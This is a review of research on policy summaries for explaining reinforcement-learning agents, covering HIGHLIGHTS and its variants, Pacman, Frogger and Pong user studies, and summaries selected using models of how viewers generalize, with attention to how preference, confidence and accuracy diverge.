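# Policy summaries of agent behavior: which summaries people prefer and which help them tell agents apart

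## What a policy summary is and the two ways of scoring it

A policy summary is a short account of how an artificial agent behaves, most often a handful of video clips that an algorithm selects from many hours of the agent's activity. It lets a person form a view of the agent without watching all of it. Policy summaries, which some researchers call strategy summaries, are part of explainable reinforcement learning, the field that tries to make the behavior of programs that learn by trial and error understandable to people. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from that field in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and counted 29 on policy summaries, 13 of which present sequences of the agent's states and actions.

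Researchers score these summaries in two ways. They ask people which summary they prefer or how satisfied they are with one, and they test people on questions with right and wrong answers, such as which of two agents is better. The two kinds of score can disagree. Viewers may find lively clips informative even when the clips give them a false impression of the agent, and may be bored by clips that would help them recognize a weak agent.

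Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, use the example of a medical system to distinguish a summary from an explanation of a single decision. An explanation gives the reasons the system prescribed a certain drug to a certain patient, while a summary shows a range of patients and the treatment the system would give each of them. People see the summary before they choose between systems or decide how much to delegate to one.

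### Agents, policies and Q-values

Several of the main studies use the video game Pacman, so it serves as the example here. An agent is a program that acts step by step in an environment. In Pacman, the agent steers Pacman through a maze of pellets while ghosts chase him. A state is the situation at one moment, including where Pacman and the ghosts are and which pellets remain. An action is what the agent does next. In the version of the game that *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses, Pacman has at most four actions in any state: left, right, up and down. The policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state.

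The reward function is the scoring rule that the agent learns to maximize. In Pacman, it can follow the game's points, which are 10 for an ordinary pellet, 50 for a power pellet, and 200 for each ghost that Pacman eats while the ghosts are briefly edible after a power pellet. A designer can change how the agent plays by changing these numbers. For instance, an agent that is rewarded only for power pellets gains nothing by chasing ghosts.

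In reinforcement learning the agent plays a great many games and adjusts its policy toward higher total reward. Many agents do this by learning Q-values. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the agent's own estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

R₁ is the reward for this step, R₂ the reward for the next, and so on. E is the average over chance events, such as the ghosts' movements, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If a ghost is just to the left of Pacman, Q(s, left) should be low, because Pacman would die and miss every later pellet, while Q(s, right) may be high. But Q-values are estimates, and those of a half-trained agent can be badly wrong.

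### Choosing what to show

Amir and Amir give two reasons why simply watching an agent is a poor way to learn how it behaves. Most of what an agent does is of no interest (their example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour), and a viewer who faces a long recording may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. Reviewing the agent's behavior in every possible state is feasible only in toy environments. Amir and Amir compare their solution, a policy summary, to the highlight reels that sports scouts compile, except that a scout's reel tends to show a player's successes and a policy summary should also show failures.

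Formally, the task is to choose a set T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩ of k trajectories from recordings of the agent's runs. A trajectory is a sequence of l consecutive states with the actions the agent took in them, ⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩, which the viewer sees as a short clip. The number k limits how much time the viewer spends watching. The summary uses clips because a single state and action mean little without context. For example, a viewer learns almost nothing from one second of a car's driving.

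This formulation does not specify which k trajectories are best. *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) lists several criteria a method could use: how much the Q-values in a state differ, how varied the chosen states are, and how likely the agent is to encounter them. These criteria can conflict, because the states where the most is at stake are often rare.

A summary built on likelihood alone is the usual baseline. The researcher draws k moments uniformly at random from the agent's recorded runs, so common states appear most often. Amir and Amir call this a random summary, while later studies call it likelihood-based or frequency-based. For a self-driving car, it would mostly show uneventful highway driving. Because a single random draw can be unusually good or bad, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, generated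 ten such summaries and distributed them among their participants.

### How HIGHLIGHTS works

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that Amir and Amir introduced and tested with Pacman players, selects clips by importance. A state is important if the choice of action there makes a large difference to future reward. The algorithm measures this as the gap between the best and the worst Q-value:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

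The measure comes from research on agents that teach other agents, where a teacher with a limited amount of advice has to decide when to give it. I(s) is small in an empty corridor, where going left or right may lead to nearly the same total, and large next to a ghost, where one move keeps the game going and another ends it.

The algorithm runs the agent through simulated games, 50 in the original study, and scores every state as it comes up. It keeps a queue of at most k clips, ordered by importance, with k set to 5. While the queue has room, any state can enter. Once it is full, a new state's clip replaces the least important one only if the new state scores higher.

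To give the viewer context, HIGHLIGHTS keeps a rolling record of the last 40 states. When an important state enters the queue, the algorithm waits ten more steps and then saves the record, so the clip shows the 29 states before the important one, the state itself and the ten after it. To keep clips from overlapping, no other state can enter the queue for the next 50 steps. This means that if a moderately important state enters and a far more important one follows 20 steps later, the second state never gets its own clip and comes too late to appear in the first state's clip.

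A deeper weakness is that HIGHLIGHTS scores states using the agent's own Q-values. Amir and Amir point out that a poor agent may fail to recognize the states that people would consider important. A viewer comparing two agents may also see them in different situations, because HIGHLIGHTS selects each agent's clips using that agent's Q-values.

HIGHLIGHTS can also fill a summary with very similar states. If the highest-scoring states in Pacman are all narrow escapes in a corridor, the summary may show five of them. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, from the same paper, changes one comparison to prevent this. It compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, measured for example by Euclidean distance between their features, and adds the new state only if it is more important than that one.

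Suppose a summary holds four clips with importance 90, 85, 80 and 40. The highest-scoring clip shows Pacman escaping down a corridor, and the lowest shows him approaching a power pellet. A new clip of a corridor escape arrives with importance 82. HIGHLIGHTS compares it with the lowest-scoring clip and replaces the power pellet clip. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares it with the most similar clip, the other corridor escape, and rejects it because its importance is lower, so the viewer still sees how the agent handles power pellets.

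Huber and colleagues later adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to work on a finished recording. Their version ranks 10,000 recorded states by importance and goes down the list, skipping any state too close to one already in the summary or to the states around that one.

### A second importance formula

Huber and colleagues also changed the importance formula itself. They replaced the worst Q-value with the second-best:

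I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − second-highestₐ Q(s, a)

The change looks small, but it can reverse the order of two states. Take two invented states with four actions each:

| State | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 9, −40 | 50 | 1 |
| B | 30, 12, 11, 10 | 20 | 18 |

A viewer could reasonably want to see either of two kinds of state. In state A, one move is disastrous and the other three are about equally good, as when a ghost blocks one of four corridors. In state B, one move is far better than the rest, as when an edible ghost is within reach. Scoring states by best minus worst ranks A higher because it measures how much the agent could lose by choosing the worst move. Best minus second-best ranks B higher because it measures how much the agent gains by choosing the best move over the next best.

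Huber and colleagues made the change because the Q-value of an action that an agent hardly ever tries can be arbitrarily low. They used the Atari version of Pacman, in which the agent chooses among nine actions: doing nothing, the four directions and the four diagonals. Pacman cannot move diagonally, so the game turns "up-left" into either "up" or "left", and the diagonals are redundant. An agent may drop some of them early in training and never learn their values. When Huber and colleagues counted how often their agents used each action, two of the three agents clearly avoided certain actions. If the −40 in state A belonged to such an action, the 50 would reflect a gap in the agent's training rather than anything about the game.

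The second formula has a weakness too. If an agent had learned the values of "left" and "up-left" equally well, it would give both the same Q-value wherever they have the same effect, so the gap between best and second-best would be zero even when a lot depended on going left. The formula suits agents that neglect their redundant actions, which is how *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes its Pacman agents. The paper uses the second formula for Pacman and the original one for a highway-driving simulation. HIGHLIGHTS therefore selects clips somewhat differently from study to study.

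### Tests with a right answer

The most common objective test is the agent selection task. A participant sees summaries of two agents, both made by the same method, and tries to choose the agent that performs better, so random guessing is right half the time. Amir and Amir asked participants which agent should play on their behalf and paid them ten cents for each correct choice. The correct choice is the agent with the higher average game score, and the researchers hide the running score so that participants have to judge the play.

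In an agent identification task, the participant matches a summary to the agent it describes. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, showed participants one summary and three videos of about 20 seconds, each of a different agent, and asked which video matched the summary. Random guessing would be right one time in three. The difficulty depends heavily on the wrong options, since a summary of a competent agent is easy to match if the agents in the other videos perform badly.

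A reward-priority task asks which of two rewards matters more to the agent, for example speed or keeping to the right-hand lane. Septon and colleagues also let participants answer that the agent was indifferent, so the chance level is one third if participants guess all three answers equally often. A participant who guesses but never picks "indifferent" will be right half the time on pairs where the agent has a priority.

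In an action prediction task, participants say what the agent will do in a state that the summary left out. Chance accuracy is one divided by the number of actions they can choose from. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) studied the kind of generalization the task requires, in which the viewer reconstructs the policy from a few examples. Huber and colleagues added a retrospection task, in which participants describe an agent's strategy in their own words and select up to three objects, such as ghosts or power pills, that matter most to the agent. The researchers score the answers against a key they wrote beforehand, so this task has no simple chance level.

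Raw percentages are not comparable between tasks with different chance levels. Sixty percent correct is 10 points above chance when people choose between two agents, but almost 27 points above chance when they match a summary to one of three agents.

### Ratings

In a preference rating, people compare two summaries directly. Amir and Amir showed participants two summaries of the same agent, made by different methods, and asked them to rate which was more helpful for assessing the agent's abilities, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was neutral.

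People rate explanation satisfaction for one summary at a time. Most studies adapt their questions from a scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which defines satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system. Because this definition depends on what users feel, a person who has confidently misunderstood an agent can still give a high rating. The scale covers understandability, sufficiency of detail, completeness, usefulness, accuracy, trustworthiness and the feeling of being satisfied.

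The adaptations vary. Huber and colleagues asked whether the videos gave an idea of the agents' strategies, contained enough detail, contained irrelevant detail and were useful for the task. Admoni and colleagues used eight statements, including one about whether the summary accurately reflected the agent's behavior. Their participants could judge accuracy to some extent because they had first watched two minutes of the agent in full episodes, whereas people who have seen only the summary have nothing to check it against.

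A confidence rating records how sure a participant is of an answer they just gave. It is as subjective as the other ratings, but because each answer is right or wrong, researchers can check whether participants are more confident when they are correct.

### Who sees which summary

In a within-subject design, every participant sees all the summary types. The summaries are compared within each person, so it matters less that some participants know Pacman better than others. The drawback is that earlier summaries can affect responses to later ones. Amir and Amir, who used this design, randomized the order, which spreads this effect evenly across the summary types but doesn't remove it.

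In a between-subject design, each participant sees only one type of summary. Septon and colleagues and Huber and colleagues both divided their participants into four groups this way. Seeing one type can't affect how a participant responds to another, but differences between people add noise, so the study needs more participants to detect the same effect. Satisfaction ratings also mean something different, because participants give them without knowing what the alternative looks like. Participants can't give a preference rating, since that requires seeing both summaries.

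Admoni and colleagues used both scoring methods in one study. Every participant rated a text summary and a video summary of the same agent, then did the identification task with only one of the two types. This design can detect a smaller difference in ratings than in accuracy, even with the same participants.

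## Choosing the better Pacman player: the 2018 HIGHLIGHTS experiments

In their two 2018 experiments, Amir and Amir measured both which summaries participants preferred and how accurately the same participants chose the better Pacman player. HIGHLIGHTS beat unselected clips on both measures, but its lead was less consistent in preference than in accuracy. Participants who chose more accurately were often no more confident.

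### Three agents and two tasks

Amir and Amir trained three agents for different numbers of episodes, or games. The weakest trained for 200 episodes and then averaged 2,262 points. The middle agent trained for 400 and averaged 2,732, and the strongest trained for 2,000 and averaged 3,826. The 200/400 pair is the hardest to tell apart because their averages differ by only 470 points, compared with 1,094 for the 400/2,000 pair and 1,564 for the 200/2,000 pair.

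Each summary had five clips of 40 states, with the score hidden. Besides the random summary, Amir and Amir used a baseline they named First, made up of the first five clips from the agent's play. It approximates what people see if they watch an agent from the start until they run out of time.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read a tutorial on Pacman and had to pass a quiz on the rules. In the agent selection task they made nine choices, one for each pair of agents under each of three summary methods. Participants who made all nine choices correctly earned 90 cents on top of their base payment of $1.50. After each choice they explained their reasons and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

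Participants rated their preferences after choosing between agents. To keep the session short, each person compared only four pairs of summaries, covering two of the three agents. Fewer people therefore contributed to each preference result than to each accuracy result, which makes a real preference easier to miss. However, participants had already used summaries nine times to pick an agent, so they had some experience of what the clips were useful for.

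Amir and Amir report accuracy as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio divides the odds under one summary method by the odds under another. If people were right half the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 in favor of HIGHLIGHTS would mean they were right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS, and a ratio of 12.09 would mean about 92%. By the paper's convention, a ratio between 1.5 and 3 is a small effect and one above 5 is large.

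### HIGHLIGHTS against unselected clips

In the first experiment, 40 people chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with First summaries (odds ratio 12.09) or random summaries (odds ratio 2.38). The paper reports p = 0.001 for the comparison with random summaries, but its test statistic (χ² = 6.93) corresponds to p of about 0.008, which is still significant.

The advantage over First summaries held for all three pairs of agents, but the advantage over random clips was significant only for the 400/2,000 pair. Amir and Amir find this unsurprising because the 200- and 400-episode agents play so similarly that the choice is hard with any summary, while the 200- and 2,000-episode agents differ so much that random clips are enough.

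First summaries were especially misleading for the 200/2,000 pair, although by that reasoning the pair should have been easy. Participants often described the strongest agent as risky, and one wrote that it "made some risky turns which will end his play" before the weaker agent's. Amir and Amir suggest that the 2,000-episode agent took more risks early in the game. It had also learned to escape ghosts and to eat power pellets so it could eat the ghosts, but its First summary did not show these skills, so people saw the risks without seeing what the agent could gain from them.

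This explanation is plausible, but it comes from participants' comments, not a separate test. A single reckless-looking opening could also have misled all the participants if they saw the same First summary. Amir and Amir mention that different participants could see different random summaries, but describe no such variation for First.

Some participants explained their choice by citing a skill, such as eating ghosts. Others cited how an agent moved in general ("He went the way I would have") or a single event, such as Pacman nearly getting cornered. With HIGHLIGHTS summaries, people mostly cited specific skills for the two easier pairs, but for the 200/400 pair they more often gave a general impression or described the state of the board. One participant wrote, "B has more of the screen cleared." Participants could see this even though the score was hidden, but it is weak evidence of skill,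 because a clip from late in a game shows a fairly empty board whichever agent is playing.

Participants also tended to prefer HIGHLIGHTS. The median rating was 6 against First summaries and 5 against random ones, with ratings arranged so that 7 always favors HIGHLIGHTS and 4 is neutral. But the preference was significant only for the 2,000-episode agent, where the median was 7 against First summaries (p < 0.001) and 6 against random ones (p = 0.009).

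Amir and Amir offer two explanations for the weaker preference with the other agents. The first is that a weak agent has few skills, so any selection of clips looks much the same, whereas the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the strongest agent showed it luring and eating ghosts. If so, participants correctly noticed that the summaries hardly differed. The second is that weak agents have less accurate Q-values, so HIGHLIGHTS selects worse clips for them. In that case, HIGHLIGHTS works less well on poor agents, which are the ones a user most needs to recognize. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the agents with fewer skills also had less training.

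The preference and accuracy results agree on the broad ranking, with HIGHLIGHTS ahead of random clips and further ahead of First summaries. Amir and Amir do not report whether the participants who preferred HIGHLIGHTS were also the ones who chose better with it.

### Adding variety

The second experiment had 48 participants and followed the same procedure. Amir and Amir dropped First, which had done significantly worse than random clips, and added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids near-identical states.

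On the 200/400 pair, which was the hardest choice, people were more likely to pick the better agent with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS (odds ratio 4.2, p = 0.007). The two methods did not differ significantly on the other two pairs. Part of the gap on the 200/400 pair arose because people did worse with HIGHLIGHTS than they had in the first experiment. Amir and Amir argue that inattention does not explain the gap, because every participant saw both methods and inattentive participants would have done worse with both. When they pooled the HIGHLIGHTS results from the two experiments, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was still significantly better.

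Both methods beat random clips in this experiment, with odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS over random clips was significant for all three pairs, and it remained significant when Amir and Amir combined the data from both experiments. Together, these results are stronger evidence that selecting important states helps than the first experiment alone.

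Participants' comments suggest why variety mattered for the 200/400 pair. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the 200-episode agent included a clip in which the ghosts caught Pacman, and the summary of the 400-episode agent showed Pacman eating ghosts. Many participants cited one of these events. They chose the right agent, but on weak evidence, because a better agent can also get caught. If the clips had shown the 400-episode agent dying and the 200-episode agent eating a ghost, the same reasoning would have led to the wrong choice. Amir and Amir recognize that viewers may give single events too much or too little weight, and propose telling them how likely each situation is.

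The statistics do not rule out this danger, because a low p-value means only that another group of people would probably respond similarly to these clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV might still choose less informative clips for another pair of agents.

A study with a different game supports the idea that viewers need to see both successes and failures. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, showed 82 people clips from Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. Three agents differed in how far they could see and in what they were rewarded for, and 11 methods selected the clips. Participants judged how capable each agent was of reaching advanced levels and how much help it needed. Sequeira and Gervasio compared the pattern of answers across the three agents with the agents' actual results, using a score that runs from 0 for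 a perfect match to 1 for a complete mismatch:

| Clips shown | Mismatch on reaching advanced levels | Mismatch on needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable moments only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Difficult moments only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half favorable, half difficult | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Common situations only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Summaries that mixed favorable and difficult moments worked well on both questions, but summaries with one clip of each of six kinds gave a poor picture of the agents. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that mixing six kinds confused people. Clips of common situations, which resemble the random baseline in Pacman, gave people almost exactly the right impression of which agents would reach high levels but a badly wrong impression of which agents needed help. A summary's accuracy score therefore depends a good deal on the question the researcher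 asks.

In the Pacman experiment, people's preferences barely reflected the gain in accuracy from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For the 400-episode agent, the median rating was 3, one step from neutral toward HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (p = 0.1). Amir and Amir call this marginally significant, but it misses the usual 0.05 threshold. For the 2,000-episode agent, the median was neutral. The preference for HIGHLIGHTS over random clips was similar to before, with a median of 5, and was again significant only for the strongest agent, this time barely (p = 0.05).

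No participant compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with random clips. Amir and Amir infer that people would prefer HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, because participants preferred it to HIGHLIGHTS and preferred HIGHLIGHTS to random clips. The evidence that participants preferred HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to HIGHLIGHTS comes from one agent and has a p-value of 0.1, so the evidence that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improves accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that people like it more.

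### Confidence that did not follow accuracy

Participants rated their confidence after every choice, so the confidence and accuracy results can be set side by side pair by pair:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against First, experiment 1 | Higher on all three pairs | Higher on 400/2,000 and 200/2,000 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random, experiment 1 | Higher on 400/2,000 only | No difference on 400/2,000; mixed on the other pairs |
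| HIGHLIGHTS against random, experiment 2 | Higher on all three pairs | No difference |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, experiment 2 | Higher on 200/400 only | Higher on 200/400 and 200/2,000 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random, experiment 2 | Higher overall | Higher on 200/2,000 only |

The "mixed" entry reflects a labeling error in the paper. Amir and Amir report that people were more confident with random clips on one pair (odds ratio 2.21) and more confident with HIGHLIGHTS on another (2.3), but they label both as the low-difficulty pair. Since they discuss the 400/2,000 pair separately, one of the two results must belong to the 200/400 pair, but the paper doesn't make clear which.

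The clearest mismatch between accuracy and confidence was in the second experiment. People were considerably more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips (odds ratio 3.06), but no more confident in their choices. Accuracy also rose without a rise in confidence on the 400/2,000 pair in the first experiment. On the 200/2,000 pair in the second experiment, people were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS, but not significantly more accurate.

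Amir and Amir suggest that viewers do not know what a summary has left out. Viewers who have watched five uneventful clips may think the clips are enough to judge the agent, because they cannot tell that the informative moments are missing.

An experiment with the video game Pong gives this idea some support. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, showed people sets of states that a player supposedly considered critical, meaning that its choice of action there mattered greatly. One set left out a situation in which the paddle has to move up at once to reach the ball. People who saw this incomplete set did not rate the player as significantly less trustworthy than people who saw the complete one, but trust fell sharply when a set showed the player making a wrong move. The incomplete set made people somewhat more inclined to take over from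 the player, but the effect was weak (p = 0.11). With 72 participants spread over six conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results are consistent with people noticing a visible mistake much more readily than an omission.

People may notice the missing information when they look for it. In their 2018 paper, Amir and Amir proposed interfaces that let people explore an agent's behavior, and *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares such a tool, ASQ-IT, with HIGHLIGHTS. Four of the five people who used HIGHLIGHTS became less confident during the session because the videos did not give them helpful information, and all five felt they lacked control over what they saw. Yet four of the five had guessed the correct trigger for the agent's behavior after only two videos, compared with two of the eight people who used ASQ-IT.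 These groups are far too small to rank the tools, but falling confidence does not have to mean worse answers.

Amir and Amir compared average confidence between summary methods in the Pacman experiments, but did not report whether each participant was more confident when they chose correctly. People could know which of their answers were likely to be wrong even if their average confidence barely changed between methods. The following year, Amir and colleagues recommended that researchers check whether people's confidence correlates with their ability to predict an agent's behavior.

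Later studies with the same game also found a weak link between people's self-reports and their performance. Pierson's *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance* gave 232 people HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, explanations based on data about the agent's play, or both. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers, but the trust people reported in an assessment did not directly track their performance. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants used four explanation methods to identify a Pacman agent's goal. Only one method led to better than random accuracy, and participants were generally overconfident. Their accuracy did not correlate with how easy they found the task or how well they felt they understood the explanation.

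The Frogger study is a partial exception. Confidence did not differ significantly overall across the 11 kinds of summary, although people's impressions of the agents did. But people were most confident after a single long clip of the agent going from a difficult situation to a favorable one, which gave a fairly accurate picture, and least confident after the confusing mixture of six kinds.

### How far the Pacman results reach

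All three Pacman agents had the same goal and differed only in skill. This makes the task easier, because a viewer who knows the rules can look for signs of skill, such as eating ghosts or escaping from them, without working out what the agent is trying to do. The experiments therefore support using HIGHLIGHTS to compare skill, but they do not show whether it helps people recognize different goals.

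Even for comparing skill, HIGHLIGHTS summaries do not help in every game. In *I Don't Think So* (2021), people who saw them for Frogger agents struggled to identify the better agent.

The reliance on the agent's own Q-values is harder to assess. In these experiments each Q-value was a weighted sum of seven game features, and the weights learned in training could still be poor after only 200 episodes. Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents, so that the choice of moments to show people would not depend only on a weak agent's own scores.

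Huang and colleagues see an advantage in showing the states that a weak agent itself rates as important. Their measure of importance resembles the one in HIGHLIGHTS but compares the best Q-value with the average instead of the worst. They imagine a self-driving car that rates stopping at an empty crosswalk as critical. A prospective passenger who sees this in the car's summary can tell that the car has learned something wrong about driving, and can decline to ride in it. If the clips were chosen using better-trained agents' ratings, the passenger might never see this warning.

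The Pong experiment shows how much such a warning depends on the viewer. One set of states included a situation that the player wrongly treated as critical, like the car at the empty crosswalk. This set did not significantly lower people's trust, although Huang and colleagues note a trend in that direction. People reacted strongly only when the player made the wrong move in a truly critical situation. Experts may therefore learn something from a weak agent's misjudged priorities, but other viewers may miss them unless the clips also show the agent making a mistake.

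## Predicting an agent's actions: summaries built on models of the viewer

In the Pacman experiments, people only had to decide which of two agents played better. Someone who works alongside an agent needs to predict what it will do next, including in situations where they have never seen it act. Action prediction tasks test this ability, and some researchers also select clips to support it. They model how a viewer generalizes from examples, then pick the clips from which that modeled viewer could best reconstruct the agent's policy, whereas HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by importance.

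Summaries built on models of the viewer have sometimes helped people predict an agent's actions better, but by much less than simulations suggested. Most of the studies did not ask people to rate the summaries.

### Two models of a viewer

Lage and colleagues compared two models of the viewer. A viewer who uses imitation learning expects the agent to do what it did in similar states, without considering its goal. A viewer who uses inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the clips, then plans the best actions under that reward.

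A gridworld, a map of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time, shows how the two can disagree. The first two maps below follow an example from *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022), and the third is invented. A delivery robot loses one point for each step and three for each square of mud it crosses. The viewer knows that the robot may lose points for both steps and mud, but not how many.

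| Map | Mud squares on the direct route | Extra steps to go around | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 1 | 2 | Goes around |
| Clip 2 | 1 | 4 | Goes through the mud |
| New map | 2 | 4 | ? |

The imitation viewer finds the new map most like clip 2, with a wide barrier of mud straight ahead, so it predicts that the robot will go through. The inverse reinforcement learning viewer infers from clip 1 that a square of mud is at least as bad as two steps, and from clip 2 that it is no worse than four. Crossing two squares of mud must then be at least as bad as taking four extra steps, so it predicts a detour. The second viewer is right, because the robot would lose six points by crossing the mud and four by taking the detour.

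Inverse reinforcement learning is not always the better strategy for a viewer, because it requires knowing how each action changes the state. That is easy to see when a robot moves one square, but hard to see when a drug alters a patient's blood.

### Selecting examples for a modeled viewer

Lage and colleagues state the selection problem as follows:

maximize ρ(π̂(T, M), π*) over all summaries T of size k

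Here π* is the agent's true policy, M is the model of the viewer, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that the modeled viewer reconstructs from summary T. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

For the imitation viewer, the algorithm links each state to similar states and spreads known actions along the links. It builds the summary one state at a time, always adding the state that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the rest.

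For the inverse reinforcement learning viewer, every clip rules out some reward functions. If the agent took action a in state s, then a must be worth at least as much as any alternative a′:

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

The vector w holds the reward weights, and μ(s, a) holds the expected total of each feature, such as mud squares or steps, from taking action a in state s. In clip 1, going around takes two more steps but avoids one square of mud, so w(mud) ≤ 2w(step), where both weights are negative. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of clips that rules out as many reward functions as the whole policy would, and fills any remaining space with random clips.

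Lage and colleagues first tested these summaries on programs that stood in for viewers. They used a gridworld with tiles of five colors, a tiny version of Pacman, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent reads six measurements and decides whether to give each of two drugs. Reconstruction was generally best when the same model was used to select the summary and reconstruct the policy. The main exception was Pacman, where the inverse reinforcement learning viewer did about equally well with either summary. With matched summaries, imitation predicted actions more accurately in Pacman and the HIV simulator, while inverse reinforcement learning was more accurate in the gridworld.

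In the simulations in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), some summaries for Pacman and HIV held up better than others when the viewer used the model the summary was not built for, but none did in the gridworld.

### How people predicted

Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one summary, made for one of the two viewer models, in either the gridworld or the HIV simulator. After a practice round they predicted the agent's actions in nine states that the summary left out, with the summary still on screen, and then described how they had decided. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that medical knowledge would not help.

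| | HIV simulator | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the imitation summary | 45% | 38% |
| Accuracy with the inverse reinforcement learning summary | 33% | 37% |
| Accuracy from random guessing | 25% | 20% |
| People who described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| People who described inverse reinforcement learning | One person | 27% |

In the HIV simulator, most people matched each new bar chart of measurements to the most similar one in the summary. They predicted the agent's actions significantly better with the summary made for that strategy (p < 0.001). This is the study's best evidence that the choice of viewer model affects how well people predict.

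However, the 12-point difference may not carry over to other states. Lage and colleagues chose the nine test states partly so that the modeled viewers would do well with matched summaries and badly with mismatched ones. On those nine states, the modeled imitation viewer scored 67% with its own summary and 33% with the other. Over all the states outside the summaries, the gap was much smaller, at 89% against 76%. The imitation summary also showed twelve separate states, while the other showed short sequences. Consecutive states may resemble each other, so part of the benefit could have come from seeing more varied examples.

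In the gridworld, the type of summary made no significant difference (p = 0.24), but the way people reasoned did. The 20 people who described working out the agent's goal, usually reaching a blue square, averaged 66%. The 11 who described imitation averaged 27%. Most of the others gave descriptions too vague to classify, and the overall averages imply that they also scored about 27%. Eight of the 20 who described working out the goal had seen the summary made for imitation, so this way of reasoning did not depend on having the matching summary.

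People gave these descriptions after making their predictions, and more attentive people may have been both more likely to notice the goal and better at the task. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) collected explanations while people were still learning two gridworld tasks. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 reasoned mostly about costs and rewards and two mostly copied earlier examples. The 15 also predicted better than most of the others, although each group they outperformed had four people or fewer.

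People scored well below the modeled viewers with matched summaries, who scored between 67% and 100% on the same test states. One reason may be that people noticed different features. Some gridworld participants thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, despite instructions explaining that it navigated only by color. An algorithm that selects examples by tile color cannot account for that mistake.

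Participants in the study by Lage and colleagues did not rate the summaries, so the study provides evidence only about accuracy. Because no group saw HIGHLIGHTS or random summaries, it also cannot show whether modeling the viewer works better than selecting by importance.

### Driving styles and unfamiliar rooms

Lage and colleagues built on a driving experiment from *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017). Participants watched a simulated car in traffic, then saw six new situations and chose which of four paths best matched the car's driving style. The modeled viewers all used inverse reinforcement learning but differed in how precisely they reasoned.

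An exact viewer discards every reward function for which the car's path is not perfectly optimal. One clip was enough for this viewer to identify the car's reward function, because every other candidate would have produced at least a slightly different path. Real people cannot see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried five approximate viewers that treat similar paths as equivalent in various ways. The most successful one discarded a reward function only if the best path under it was far from the path in the clip.

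The researchers recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. They scored each answer by the participant's confidence, from 1 to 7, and made the score negative if the answer was wrong. Clips chosen for the best approximate viewer led to higher scores than the single clip for the exact viewer (p = 0.025). But those scores were not significantly higher than the scores of a further 28 people who saw eight clips of randomly chosen traffic situations (p = 0.23). The first result probably overstates the method's benefit a little, since the researchers picked the best of five versions before testing it.

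In some situations the car could either speed up and merge ahead of another car or brake and merge behind it. People who had seen only one of these maneuvers did worse on questions about the other than people who had seen neither, apparently because they expected the car to do the same thing every time. Huang and colleagues then added clips to cover every maneuver and tested 53 more people. The clips chosen using the best approximate model of the viewer now beat the random ones (p = 0.049, without correction for multiple comparisons), but random clips that covered every maneuver did not do significantly better than the original random ones (p = 0.159). Variety had also helped in Pacman, where HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people make the hardest choice between agents.

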